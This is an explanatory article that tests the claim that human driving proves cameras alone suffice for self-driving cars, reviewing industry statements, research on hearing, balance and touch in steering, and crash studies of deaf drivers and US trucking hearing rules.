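# Human driving as a benchmark for self-driving cars: do hearing, touch and the sense of motion show that vision alone is not enough?

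## What is the argument from human driving, and what has been said against it?

In a self-driving car, a computer does some or all of the driving. Companies disagree about which sensors it needs to detect what is on the road around it. Tesla, the American electric-car maker, relies on cameras. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, combines cameras with laser and radio sensors. Tesla's best-known justification is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so a car with cameras and a good enough computer should be able to drive too. This is the human-driver argument. Critics usually make one of two replies. The many-senses objection is that people also use hearing, touch and the sense of motion to drive, so their driving does not show that vision is enough. The crash-rate objection is that people crash too often, whatever senses they use, to be the standard for a machine.

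### Sensors and degrees of automation

Engineers call each physical way of sensing a sensing modality. Cameras sense light, and each pixel records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it from one direction. Cameras capture fine detail, including the text on signs, but they depend on light from other sources, so they work less well in darkness and glare. The image doesn't record distances, so software has to work them out.

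Lidar measures distance directly by emitting laser pulses and timing their reflections. The echo from a car 30 metres away returns after about 0.2 millionths of a second. Many such measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar emits radio waves and measures distance from their reflections. It also measures how fast an object approaches or recedes, using the shift in frequency that motion causes (the Doppler effect). Its picture is coarser than lidar's, but it works well in fog, rain and snow. Lidar and radar both emit their own signals, so they work in complete darkness.

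Two other sensors resemble human senses besides sight. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures the car's own acceleration and rotation, much as the balance organs of the inner ear do for a person. A microphone picks up sounds such as sirens, but neither sensor gives a view of the road. A vision-only system perceives its surroundings with cameras and without lidar or radar, though it may still measure its own motion.

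It also matters how much of the driving the computer does. With driver assistance, the car may steer, brake and change lanes, but a human watches the road and stays responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours it was designed for. Tesla has both kinds. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it sells to car owners, is driver assistance. According to a footnote in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator, it requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The Tesla robotaxis that run with nobody at the controls use an automated driving system, as Waymo's do.

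Marc Pollefeys, a computer-vision researcher at ETH Zurich, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that an automatic brake backing up a human driver can be allowed to miss an occasional pedestrian, while a system in sole control has a margin for error of fractions of a percent.

### From Autonomy Day to the robotaxis

Camera-based driving predates the dispute over whether vision alone is enough. *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Andrew Miller's essay in the magazine Asterisk, begins its history with the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, whose team demonstrated camera-guided driving on a 1,600-kilometre road journey in 1995. The computer drove 95% of the way, but it judged distance by comparing successive video frames, which took dangerously long when another car cut in sharply ahead. Ten years later a Stanford University car called Stanley won a 132-mile desert race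 organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Stanley carried five laser scanners, a colour camera and two radar antennas, and its software combined their readings into one model of the terrain. Most of the industry followed that example, including the Google project that became Waymo.

Tesla publicly attacked this consensus at its Autonomy Day event on 22 April 2019. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told the audience that "lidar is a fool's errand" and that anyone relying on it was doomed. Andrej Karpathy, who then directed Tesla's work on AI, gave the reasoning by pointing out that many of his listeners had driven to the event without "shooting lasers" out of their eyes, according to the transcript *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*.

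Karpathy then addressed the obvious worry about judging distance by sight. Two eyes see each point from slightly different places, and the brain triangulates. Animals with eyes on the sides of their heads get a similar result by bobbing their heads. Even a motionless person with one eye shut can judge distance roughly from perspective and other cues. He described three ways a computer can estimate distance from camera images. Tesla had rebuilt a street in three dimensions from six seconds of video. It had also trained a neural network to estimate the distance of other cars, using radar measurements as the correct answers. Finally, it had reproduced research in which a network learns depth from raw video by being trained to keep its estimates consistent from one frame to the next.

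Two years later, at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Karpathy put the argument more carefully. "Obviously humans drive around with vision," he said, as reported in TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), but "the big question" was whether artificial networks could do the same. Tesla's answer was "an unequivocal yes", and the company had begun shipping cars without radar.

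The argument has changed little since. In its 2025 filing, Tesla describes its approach as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks". When asked in early 2026 why he was so sure of cameras, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, asked how the questioner had got there that day. Many people had driven with their own eyes, Elluswamy (2026) said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, and self-driving was "not a sensor problem. It's an AI problem." He said that the cameras already captured enough information, and that engineers of the DARPA period had needed other sensors because their computers were not yet intelligent enough to extract it.

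Miller interprets the same history differently, attributing Dickmanns' trouble with cars that cut in to the physics of vision, which the algorithms of the day could not overcome. Both interpretations fit the events of 1995, since either a faster computer with better software or a laser would have helped Dickmanns.

### What the argument claims

The argument from human driving is an existence proof. People drive using the light that reaches their eyes, so that light must contain enough information for driving. If so, a camera can capture that information, and the remaining problem is computation. The argument does not require eyes to be the best instrument for driving.

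Karpathy added that people designed signs, signals and lane markings for other people to look at, so the information on the road is visual. A few lidar points may not show whether an object in the lane is a tyre or a plastic bag, but a picture can. Only a picture shows whether a pedestrian is absorbed in a phone, or whether a cyclist is glancing back because he is about to merge. Karpathy concluded that powerful visual recognition is "absolutely necessary" for autonomy and that lidar is a crutch, good for quick demonstrations that avoid the hard part.

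That reasoning shows that a car needs cameras, which nobody in the dispute denies. Waymo's cars have them too. It gives much less support to the claim that cameras are enough. Highway engineers put traffic lights where drivers will see them, but a car also has to detect hazards that nobody made easy to see, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes or a branch lying on the road.

Set out in steps, the human-driver argument runs as follows:

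1. People drive by vision alone.
2. Cameras give a computer what eyes give the brain.
3. A computer can do with that input what the brain does with it.
4. Therefore cameras and a computer suffice to drive as well as people do.

Critics can contest each premise. On cameras and eyes, Musk acknowledged in October 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night (Popa 2026), though his admission does not establish whether the cameras or the software are at fault. On computers and brains, the neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman of Harvard Medical School told Autonomous Vehicle International in 2022 that human vision was still far superior to the best algorithms at most visual tasks. He was speaking of the networks of that year and expected machines to catch up.

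The conclusion is also narrower than what Tesla promises. In October 2025 Musk told investors he was all but certain of reaching unsupervised driving "at a safety level much greater than human", according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). No human driver has shown that eyesight allows this, so human driving is not an existence proof for it. Tesla could add the premise that a computer will make better use of the same light because it watches every direction at once and never tires. That is a reasonable prediction, but the evidence for it has to come from how machines drive.

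Elluswamy offered evidence of that kind in July 2026. He told investors, on a call transcribed by AllMind (2026), that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and without a "notable" incident, and that this proved "safe, comfortable, and affordable autonomy with just cameras" was possible. That distance is too short to prove it. Tesla's own figure for the average American driver, which Miller cites, is one major collision in roughly 505,000 miles. If collisions come at a steady rate, an average driver has about a 47% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. The record is also disputed. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the front seat.

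### Two objections

Miller makes both of the usual replies near the end of his essay. He finds the human-driver argument memorable but misleading, because "humans don't actually drive with vision alone". They hear sirens, screeching tyres and the shouts of pedestrians. They also feel g-forces, vibration and the loss of traction. Miller attributes these feelings to proprioception, the body's sense of its own position and movement, though much of this information comes from the inner ear and the skin.

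Miller adds that people read other drivers' intentions from faces and gestures in ways no computer can. This is a different kind of objection, because drivers see faces and gestures. If he is right, the objection weakens the premise that a computer can match the brain but does not affect the premise about vision.

The fact that people use other senses doesn't show how much those senses contribute. Kreiman also said that people navigate mostly with their eyes and use hearing "to a lesser degree", and he still thought nature shows that vision is probably enough for driving. Someone can accept everything on Miller's list and still side with Tesla if the items on it matter little.

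Miller also objects that, despite all these advantages, "humans are terrible drivers" who kill more than a million people a year worldwide. He argues that people would be much safer if they could shoot lasers from their eyes, and since cars can use lasers, he sees no reason to limit them to human senses. He can accept every premise of the argument from human driving and still object, because he questions whether driving as well as a human is good enough.

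However, a high crash rate supports the case for lidar only if poor sensing causes a good share of the crashes. Where the driver was drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, a computer with ordinary eyesight and steady attention would already do better. Iain Whiteside, then principal scientist at the self-driving company Five, tried to address this in the same 2022 feature. He called it "a bit of a lazy opinion" that cars can do without lidar because people do, and pointed to crashes in which a driver misjudges another vehicle's speed or distance, both of which lidar estimates precisely.

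One objection is that human drivers have a rich set of senses, and the other is that they drive badly even with all of them. The two objections are compatible, but anyone who makes both has to accept that having more senses is not enough to make a driver safe.

### Waymo's position

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made the company's case in a talk at the start-up school of the investment firm Y Combinator, which Electrek and others reported in August 2026. He accepted that people can drive with just their eyes and called this a "proof of existence", according to the fuller quotation in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). His case therefore doesn't rely on Miller's account of the senses or on any doubt about human eyesight. He said cameras alone are "a very reasonable way to go" for a company that wants roughly to match human performance, or to build an assistance product. He disagrees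 with Tesla about full autonomy at a "strongly superhuman" level of safety, where he argues that weak sensing makes progress level off too early.

Dolgov grants the premise that Miller attacks. Like Miller, he wants a standard above the human one, and he adds the engineering claim that cameras alone will not reach it. Electrek goes further than Dolgov did when it summarizes him as arguing that cameras fall short of the standard for a driverless car. He said that cameras can approximately match a human driver. Whether that is good enough for a driverless car depends on where a regulator or a company sets the standard.

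His colleague Srikanth Thirumalai answered Elluswamy's slogan almost directly. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," he said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), where he also said that better AI cannot fully make up for inadequate sensing. Elluswamy would be unlikely to reject the principle, since he agreed, when asked about extra mirrors at intersections, that a car cannot see around a corner. They disagree about how often the camera images lack what the car needs in the moments that decide whether a crash happens. Human driving cannot settle this, because people who miss something in the dark seldom know whether a better brain would have found it in the same light.

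### What follows if people do use other senses

If Miller is right that people drive by more than sight, the human-driver argument no longer proves that vision alone is enough, because its only example is not one of driving by vision alone. Driving by vision alone could still be possible.

To show that images lack something a driver needs, a critic must also establish that people drive less safely without the other sense, not just less comfortably, and that images cannot provide the same information. For example, a driver may hear an ambulance before it comes into view. That early warning counts against cameras only if it prevents crashes and cameras facing every way could not have caught the flashing lights, or other traffic pulling aside, in time. Similarly, a driver feels a skid through the seat, but a skid also changes how the scene moves across the windscreen. The question is whether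 a computer can read that change quickly and accurately enough to act on it.

The first premise has a stronger and a weaker version. Karpathy said that people "drive with vision only", while Dolgov said that they *can* drive with just their eyes. Karpathy's version is false as a description of everyday driving, because drivers sometimes brake when they hear a horn. But an existence proof needs only the weaker version. If people who cannot hear drive as safely as everybody else, other drivers' use of hearing does not refute the proof.

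Even a human sense that passed both tests would not show that a car needs lidar, because a car would need a microphone to hear and an IMU to sense balance. Tesla uses such instruments. Elluswamy says the network that drives its cars takes in the vehicle's speed, its steering and audio as well as video, and in 2019 Karpathy was already using IMU readings from customers' cars to reconstruct the paths they had driven. "Camera-only" is therefore a loose name for a car that watches the road with cameras and uses other instruments to detect sound and its own motion. At its strongest, the many-senses objection would show that a car needs those other instruments. Humans cannot time laser pulses or detect radio echoes through fog, so the case for lidar and radar has to rest on something other than human senses.

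## What do drivers learn through hearing, touch and balance?

A common claim is that 90% of the information a driver uses is visual. Sivak (1996), in *The Information That Drivers Use*, searched the literature for the origin of claims like this and reviewed the evidence for them. He concluded that nobody had the data to work out an accurate figure, or a system of measurement that could produce one. If so, the 90% figure does little to settle how much the other senses matter.

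The percentage of a driver's information that comes from sight is hard to define. If information means raw detail, the eyes supply nearly all of it, but most of that detail is sky, buildings and parked cars, which rarely affect the steering. If it means influence on what the driver does next, the share changes from moment to moment. A driver reading a road sign relies on sight alone, while a driver hit by a crosswind may start correcting because of a push felt through the seat. Neither side of the argument about human driving can therefore rely on a percentage, but researchers can remove one sense and measure what drivers do worse without it.

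### What the eyes supply

When steering, a driver plans for the road ahead and corrects for disturbances such as gusts and ruts. *A review of human sensory dynamics* (Nash, Cole and Bigler, 2016) collected what was known about both tasks for engineers who build mathematical models of drivers. Only sight helps with planning, because no other sense shows the driver the shape of a bend before the car reaches it.

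Eye-tracking studies in the review show that drivers on straight roads mostly look at a point one to two seconds ahead, which is 28 to 56 metres at 100 km/h. They look towards a coming bend about a second before they turn the wheel. Many then look at the place where the inside edge of the bend appears to turn back on itself, and the angle between that point and the car's heading indicates how sharply the road curves. Land and Horwood hid most of a simulated road and found that people steered as well as before if they could still see one strip about half a second ahead and another almost a second ahead. Later work attributed much of that result to the display's slow refresh rate, so the exact distances are doubtful.

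The eyes also supply information about the car's own movement. As a car moves, the scene streams across the driver's field of view in a pattern called optic flow. On a straight path, everything streams outwards from the point the car is heading for. Xu (2016), in *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Queensland, tested how well this pattern alone can guide a driver. Shown only moving dots or a textured ground, people could tell which way they were heading to within about 1.3 degrees, but they failed to change lanes in a simulator with the same displays. A lane change takes one steering movement to leave the lane and another in the opposite direction to straighten up, and they made barely half of the second movement. With a normal view of the road, they had no trouble. Xu suggests that drivers need something to fix their eyes on, such as lane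 edges, as well as optic flow.

### How the body senses motion

A driver's inner ear, skin and muscles sense the car accelerating and turning. These sensations are called inertial cues. The inner ear senses this motion with the vestibular system, which contains two kinds of organ.

Each ear has three semicircular canals, which are fluid-filled loops that respond to rotation. When the head turns, the fluid lags behind and bends tiny hair cells. Over the range of movements that matter in driving, the nerve signal follows how fast the head is turning. In a long steady bend, the fluid catches up and the signal fades. With the values that Nash and colleagues list, it falls to about a third of its starting strength within six seconds.

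The otoliths respond to acceleration in a straight line. They are small grains embedded in a jelly that rests on sensory hairs, and when the head speeds up or slows down, the grains lag and bend the hairs. At a constant speed the grains don't lag, so they respond the same way on a smooth motorway at 100 km/h as in a parking space. They also respond to gravity, so a person in the dark cannot tell a forward acceleration from a backward tilt. Simulator designers use this effect by tilting the cabin to imitate acceleration.

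Sensors in the muscles and tendons respond to muscle length and force, which lets a driver feel the position of the steering wheel and how hard it pulls. Nash and colleagues say experienced drivers can use this to judge how the tyres are gripping. Miller's point about feeling a loss of traction refers to the same sense. The review by Nash and colleagues gives thresholds for feeling the wheel, but no figure for how early a driver can feel a skid. They say pressure from the seat may also be useful, but is hard to measure.

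The table below gives the review's estimates. A sense's noise level is the amount of random error in it, which limits how small a signal a person can detect.

| Sense | What it responds to | Noise level or threshold | Smallest noticeable change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | The car's sideways speed and rate of turn | 0.035 m/s; 0.07 degrees per second | 7–11% (rate of turn) | 100–560 ms |
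| Semicircular canals | Rate of turn | About 1.4 degrees per second | 3–13% | 5–440 ms |
| Otoliths | Acceleration and tilt | 0.015–0.038 m/s² | 2–5% | 5–440 ms |
| Arm muscles and tendons | Wheel angle and force | 0.34 degrees; 0.45 newtons | About 10% | Over 34–48 ms, before any processing in the brain |

Sight appears to be about twenty times more sensitive to turning than the semicircular canals, but the visual figures come from a simulator screen that was not to scale, so the true ratio could be quite different. The otoliths are very sensitive, with a noise level of a few thousandths of the acceleration of gravity. Most of these figures come from people sitting in the dark and concentrating on a single sensation. Thresholds are about 1.6 times as high when a person is also controlling the motion, and they rose five- or sixfold in some experiments with competing sensations.

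### Is balance faster than sight?

The ranges in the last column are wide because researchers have timed different things. The lowest figures are for the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves. It starts within 5 to 9 milliseconds of an electrical pulse to the balance nerve. The highest figures include the time a driver takes to move the wheel.

Studies disagree on whether people respond faster to balance or to sight. When Barnett-Cowan and colleagues asked people to press a button as soon as they noticed a signal, they took about 335 milliseconds to respond to a movement of the body and 235 to respond to a visual signal. Part of the gap may be the time a gentle movement takes to become noticeable. Studies of pilots controlling a simulated aircraft mostly found the reverse, with delays of 50 to 230 milliseconds for balance and 180 to 320 for sight. In a driving simulator study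 by Wierwille and colleagues, drivers reacted to artificial gusts of wind after an average of 0.56 seconds when the cabin stayed still and 0.44 seconds when it moved.

The simulator and cockpit results are more relevant to driving, because a driver who is already steering doesn't have to decide whether something has happened and then reach for a button. These results suggest that people respond about a tenth of a second sooner when they can feel the motion. Nash and colleagues are cautious about any single number, since delays seem to depend on the task and on how many other things the person is attending to.

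Speed matters because of how the brain combines the senses. In many laboratory tasks people weight each sense by its reliability. If sight gives an estimate with variance σ₁² and balance gives one with variance σ₂², the best combination has variance

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

When sight and balance are equally reliable, combining them reduces the typical error by 29%. When sight is three times as precise, adding balance reduces it by only 5%. A less precise sense therefore adds very little if there is time to wait for both, but it can add much more if its signal arrives first. Both monkeys and people rely less on sight when experimenters make the picture less clear. Drivers in fog presumably do the same, which is another reason why no fixed percentage could describe how much each sense contributes to driving. Not everyone combines the senses as the formula predicts, and in one experiment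 only three of eight participants did.

### Steering against a push

*Visuoinertial and visual feedback in online steering control* (Liu, Cooke and colleagues, 2025), a study from Radboud University in the Netherlands, is the most direct test of what felt motion adds to steering. Each of the 22 participants sat strapped into a seat on a motorised sled that moved from side to side along a short track, holding a steering wheel and watching a cartoon car on a screen. A computer kept pushing the car off the centre of its road with an unpredictable mixture of twelve rhythms, from one cycle every ten seconds to almost two a second, and the participant had to steer it back to the middle.

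In one condition the sled moved with the car on the screen, so participants both saw and felt each push. In the other the sled stayed still and they only saw it. Each participant did ten trials per condition, with two minutes of steering analysed per trial. The average distance from the centre (measured as root-mean-square error) was 0.13 metres when participants only saw the pushes and 0.08 metres when they also felt them. In one participant's example trials, an uncorrected car would have strayed by 0.167 metres. Steering by sight alone removed about a fifth of that error, and steering by sight and feeling together removed about half.

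The benefit of feeling the motion depended on how fast the disturbance was. At the slowest rhythm, people timed their corrections the same whether or not they could feel the motion. As the rhythms got faster, corrections made by sight alone became weaker and later. Sight is good enough for a slow drift towards the edge of the lane, and feeling the motion helps most with quick jolts.

Liu and colleagues then built a mathematical model of an ideal driver to explain the difference. The model keeps a running estimate of the car's position and speed, corrects it with each new measurement from the senses, and turns the wheel to keep the car central without too much effort. Each measurement is delayed and includes random error. Sight gives the car's position and speed as they were 117 milliseconds earlier, and felt motion gives its acceleration as it was 17 milliseconds earlier. Fitting the model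 to the steering data gave a typical error per measurement of 0.5 cm for seen position and 10 cm/s² for felt acceleration. The model takes 60 measurements a second.

Suppose a gust pushes the car sideways with a steady acceleration of 0.5 m/s², about a twentieth of gravity. From the moment the push begins, it is five times the error in felt acceleration. The car moves ½ × 0.5 × *t*² metres in *t* seconds, so it takes about 0.14 seconds to move 0.5 cm, the error in one visual measurement, and 0.32 seconds to move 2.5 cm, five times that error. With the assumed delays added, the push would stand out clearly to the body after about 0.02 seconds and to the eyes after about 0.43.

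The real gap is smaller than that, because the brain can average successive glimpses and, in the model, sight also picks up the car's sideways speed, which has reached 7 cm/s after 0.14 seconds. Liu and colleagues set the ratio between the two errors in advance rather than measuring it, and fitted only one overall scale for the noise in all the senses. They took the delays from earlier research, and their delay for felt motion is near the short end of the range that Nash and colleagues report. The model shows that a head start for balance could explain the results, but not how long the head start is.

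The measured difference in steering does not depend on the model, but it has its own limits. The participants looked at the car from outside, and turning the wheel set its sideways speed directly, so the task was more like a video game than a drive. When the sled stayed still, they saw movement but felt none, and that conflict may explain part of their worse performance. They may also have tried less hard, since the fitted model suggests that people were more willing to make large corrections when the sled moved them. An earlier simulator study by Nash and Cole, which used single sudden pushes, also found quicker reactions and smaller errors with motion, so it is fairly safe to conclude that motion improves steering.

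People can even steer briefly by feel alone. In *Internal models in active self-motion estimation* (2025), van Helvert, Selen and colleagues used a similar sled in complete darkness, with headphones masking the noise of the motor. Participants saw a target line 30 cm to one side. After it disappeared, they took about a second to steer themselves to where it had been. The 24 people in the analysis, who had many attempts to practise, stopped within 4.5 cm of the target in 75% of attempts. When the experimenters changed how strongly the sled responded to the wheel, people began to compensate about 0.3 seconds into the movement, before any feedback about the result. An earlier study by Stavropoulos and colleagues found that people steered much less accurately by feel when the seat moved at a nearly constant speed, as expected from how the otoliths work.

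### Changing lanes without looking

Lane changes have produced a sharper disagreement. In 2002 Guy Wallis and colleagues reported that when the picture went dark in a stationary simulator, drivers repeatedly steered towards the next lane and then straightened the wheel, leaving out the second movement that would bring the car parallel to the road. They would have driven off a real road. In 2007 the group repeated the test in a simulator that moved, and drivers made the same mistake. They steered normally again when given brief, well-timed glimpses of the road. This looked like evidence that feeling motion is of little use to a driver.

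In the same year, by contrast, Macuga, Beall and colleagues had people drive a mobility cart and found that non-visual cues do play a part in lane changing. Xu, who was a student of Wallis, criticizes the study because the cart moved at only 6 km/h and about half the participants may have learned something useful from an earlier path-following task.

Xu then tried the experiment in an ordinary Toyota saloon with seventeen drivers, all of whom had made the usual mistake in a stationary simulator. They drove at about 45 km/h at a driver-training centre while an experimenter in the passenger seat worked the pedals. In half the trials, special glasses went opaque just before the signal to change lanes. Xu scored each attempt by its return ratio, the share of the initial change of direction that the driver undid. A score of 1 means the car ended up parallel to the road, and a score near 0 means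 it was still heading off to one side.

| Condition | Average return ratio without sight |
|---|---|
| Stationary simulator, before the road test | 0.16 |
| Real car | 1.06 |
| Stationary simulator, after the road test | 0.31 |

In the real car, the drivers straightened up as completely on average with their eyes covered as they did when they could see, which gave a ratio of 1.07. They made the mistake again when they returned to the simulator.

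The disagreement probably comes from the sideways push. A lane change in a real car presses the driver first one way and then the other, and in Xu's test these pushes peaked at around 0.2 g, far above the threshold for feeling them. Wallis's 2007 simulator could rotate the driver but could hardly reproduce sustained sideways acceleration. Xu suggests that drivers expect two opposite pushes, and that without the first they don't think to make the second steering movement. If so, the cart study's conclusion that felt motion matters was correct, despite its weak method, and the moving simulator lacked the relevant motion. The real car also supplied engine noise, forces through the wheel and pressure from the seat. Xu thinks balance contributed most, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from the others.

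Drivers still steered inaccurately when they could feel the motion but could not see. Their return ratios varied more than twice as much from one attempt to the next as when they could see, and they often over- or understeered. The measure also ignores whether the car ended up in the correct lane. From the motion, drivers could tell that they had to steer back, but they had a poor idea of how far.

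With the simulator's picture on, drivers had a return ratio of 0.99 in the final session, although they sat still and felt none of the motion of a real car. People can therefore complete this manoeuvre by sight, without feeling the car move. Inertial cues matter when the view disappears or when something disturbs the car faster than the eyes can follow.

### Sound and the sense of speed

Drivers often judge their speed without looking at the speedometer, and they are not especially good at seeing changes in it. In one experiment cited by Nash and colleagues, forward speed had to jump by about half before people noticed the change within half a second from the moving picture alone. Drivers can also judge speed from engine, tyre and wind noise, which all vary with it.

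Reducing the noise makes a car seem slower. Evans found this in 1970 when people estimated the speed of a real car on the road. In Horswill and Plooy's *Auditory feedback influences perceived driving speeds* (2008), seven people watched pairs of driving videos and said whether the second was faster or slower than the first. The sound was either at its real level or 5 decibels quieter, which leaves about a third of the sound power. All seven judged the quieter scenes to be slower. The sample was small, but comparing two scenes is a more sensitive test than guessing a speed in kilometres per hour, and an earlier study that relied on such guesses had missed the effect.

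Drivers who underestimate their speed tend to go faster. Hellier and colleagues (2011), in *The influence of auditory feedback on speed choice, violations and comfort*, gave groups of people a driving game with different levels of engine noise. Those who heard no engine, or a quiet one at 65 decibels, drove faster than those who heard it at 75 or 85, even though the speedometer was visible. The game involved no real danger, so the size of the effect may differ on a road. In a 1975 simulator study, McLane and Wierwille found that removing the engine noise made people drive about 3 km/h faster than they were asked to, but did not affect how well they kept to their lane.

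Engine noise therefore helps drivers choose a speed but does little for steering. A car measures its speed directly, and drivers could get the same information by looking at the speedometer more often.

### What an ordinary driver gains

In the simulated gusts, drivers reacted in 0.44 seconds with motion and 0.56 seconds without. At those reaction times, a gentle push of 0.5 m/s² would move the car about 5 cm off course before a driver who feels the push starts to correct, and about 8 cm before a driver who only sees it does. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, that 3 cm difference hardly matters. With a push of 2 m/s², close to the peak in Xu's lane changes, the distances become 19 and 31 cm. That difference is more serious, especially on a narrow road or next to a lorry, and it would grow on a slippery surface, where a late correction can turn a slide into a spin. These figures assume that reaction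 times stay the same for stronger pushes, which is probably not quite true. For most of an ordinary journey, feeling the motion mainly makes driving smoother and more comfortable, but it affects safety in the rare moments when a car moves suddenly in a way the driver did not intend.

Hearing also warns drivers of things that are out of sight. Sound travels around corners and can be heard as easily from behind as from in front, while the eyes point one way at a time. If a driver first hears an ambulance when it is 100 metres away and approaching at 72 km/h, the driver has five seconds before it arrives, enough to slow down before a junction where buildings hide it. Horns and shouts can also draw attention to something the driver could have seen but was not looking at.

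The experiments on sound described above tested speed rather than warnings, and Nash and colleagues barely cover hearing in their review. The crash records of drivers who cannot hear are better evidence of how much audible warnings help drivers.

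## Can people still drive safely without one of these senses?

Deaf people can legally drive in the United States and many other countries. If drivers needed hearing to be safe, deaf drivers would crash clearly more often than hearing drivers. The same test works for balance and touch, because some people who have lost those senses still drive.

### Crashes among deaf drivers

*The Totally Deaf Driver in California, Part I* (Coppin and Peck, 1963) compared the accident and conviction records of deaf and hearing drivers matched by age, sex, occupation, area and yearly mileage. Deaf men had 1.8 times the accident rate of hearing men, but deaf women did not differ significantly from hearing women.

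If deafness caused the men's extra accidents, the deaf women should have had extra accidents too, unless the study included too few women to show it. Another possible cause is a lack of training, since few of the deaf drivers had taken formal driving lessons. Coppin and Peck recommended studying what kinds of accident deaf drivers had. Such a study could have shown whether they were missing sirens and horns, but the California motor vehicle department never followed up on the recommendation.

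Deaf men had about as many traffic convictions as hearing men. That is weak evidence that they did not drive much faster, although people tend to speed up when they hear less engine noise.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucks and buses in the US, later commissioned a review from ECRI Institute, a non-profit health research organisation. *Hearing, Vestibular Function, and Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Safety* (2008) covered only studies published after 1992, which left out the California study. The reviewers found 44 articles that looked relevant and used three. Ivers and colleagues asked people in Sydney about their hearing and their crashes. Gresset and colleagues compared how common hearing loss was among 70-year-old men in Quebec who had crashed and those who had not. McCloskey and colleagues made the same comparison among drivers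 over 65 in Washington State, counting only crashes that led to medical care.

In the table below, a ratio of 1 means that hearing loss made no difference. The range gives the values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Study | Group compared with other drivers | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivers, Sydney | Any hearing loss | 1.5 | 1.0–2.1 |
| Ivers, Sydney | Moderate loss | 1.9 | 1.1–3.3 |
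| Ivers, Sydney | Severe loss | 1.5 | 0.7–3.4 |
| Gresset, Quebec | Hearing impairment | 0.9 | 0.65–1.24 |
| McCloskey, Washington | Hearing impairment ever diagnosed | 1.3 | 0.9–1.8 |
| McCloskey, Washington | Owns a hearing aid and wears it to drive | 1.9 | 1.1–3.3 |
| McCloskey, Washington | Owns a hearing aid but doesn't wear it to drive | 1.7 | 0.8–3.6 |

ECRI Institute concluded that this evidence does not support the idea that people with impaired hearing crash more. It gave the conclusion its lowest passing grade, meaning that new studies had a reasonable chance of overturning it. The conclusion is slightly too strong, since the Sydney survey did find more crashes among people with moderate hearing loss. But the survey relied on people's own reports of their hearing and crashes, and it did not adjust for how far they drove.

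McCloskey's group suggested that whistling from a hearing aid might distract its wearer. Distraction would not explain why owners who left the aid at home had nearly the same ratio as owners who wore it. Owning a hearing aid may instead be a sign of worse hearing or worse health.

The three studies can't rule out a modest effect. A 20% rise in crash risk fits within the ranges for any hearing loss in Sydney, Quebec and Washington. The studies also provide little evidence about total deafness, because most of the participants with hearing loss had only partial loss, and someone with mild loss can still hear a siren. In Sydney, only 88 of the 834 people with hearing loss called it severe.

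*Age-Related Diseases and Driving Safety*, a review of older drivers, mentions a large study in a country that drives on the left, in which people with poor hearing in the right ear had more accidents. Drivers there sit on the right, so that ear is next to the window and the oncoming traffic. The study is probably the Sydney survey again, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Can the eyes make up for the ears?

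Deaf drivers may compensate by looking more. Austroads' *Relevance to the driving task*, guidance from the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, suggests that most people with hearing loss know they have it, drive more cautiously, and rely more on sight and vibrations.

If that is right, hearing loss should matter most for people who also see poorly. Rapoport, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *An International Review of Motor Vehicle Collision Risk with Medical Conditions*, found that pattern in research on older drivers. Hearing loss was associated with more collisions only when the driver also had reduced sight. The risk was 1.5 times as high for people who also had poor visual acuity (sharpness of sight) and 2.4 times as high for those who also had poor contrast sensitivity (the ability to see things that barely stand out from their background).

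Poor eyesight by itself could explain much of that. *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults* (Xu, Ehrlich and De Lott, 2026) cites a study of older drivers in which poor contrast sensitivity alone was associated with up to 2.7 times the rate of at-fault crashes and near-crashes. Compensation is still a plausible explanation for the small effect of hearing loss, but these figures cannot confirm it.

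### The American hearing rule for truck drivers

American law is stricter with people who drive trucks and buses between states. A federal rule, 49 CFR 391.41(b)(11), requires them to hear a forced whisper from at least five feet away or to have an average hearing loss of no more than 40 decibels in the better ear at three test pitches. The government adopted the rule in 1970 and allowed hearing aids a year later. In 1976 the agency then in charge of truck safety cited Coppin and Peck's study as a basis for keeping deaf people out of interstate trucking.

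A whisper test is an odd way to check whether drivers can hear the sounds that matter on a road, because some who fail it could still hear a siren, which is far louder. ECRI Institute also found that the test identifies most people with hearing loss but wrongly fails many who hear normally.

FMCSA began exempting individual drivers in 2013, when it approved 40 of 45 applicants who had applied through the National Association of the Deaf. It later reported granting more than 300 exemptions since then, and FMCSA (2026) exempted 18 more drivers in April. Exempted drivers must report any crash within seven days and submit their driving records every year. They may not carry passengers by bus between states. Each exemption lasts two years, and FMCSA can withdraw it if safety suffers.

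These drivers' later records cannot show how safe deaf truck drivers are in general, because FMCSA checks each applicant's driving record first and exempts those with a safe history. Hearing drivers chosen the same way would probably also crash less than average, so a fair comparison would have to be with them.

The numbers are also small. If 300 exempted drivers each had a 5% chance of a crash in a given year, they would have about 15 crashes between them, and chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about four. If deafness raised the risk by a fifth, it would add only three crashes, too few to distinguish from chance in a single year.

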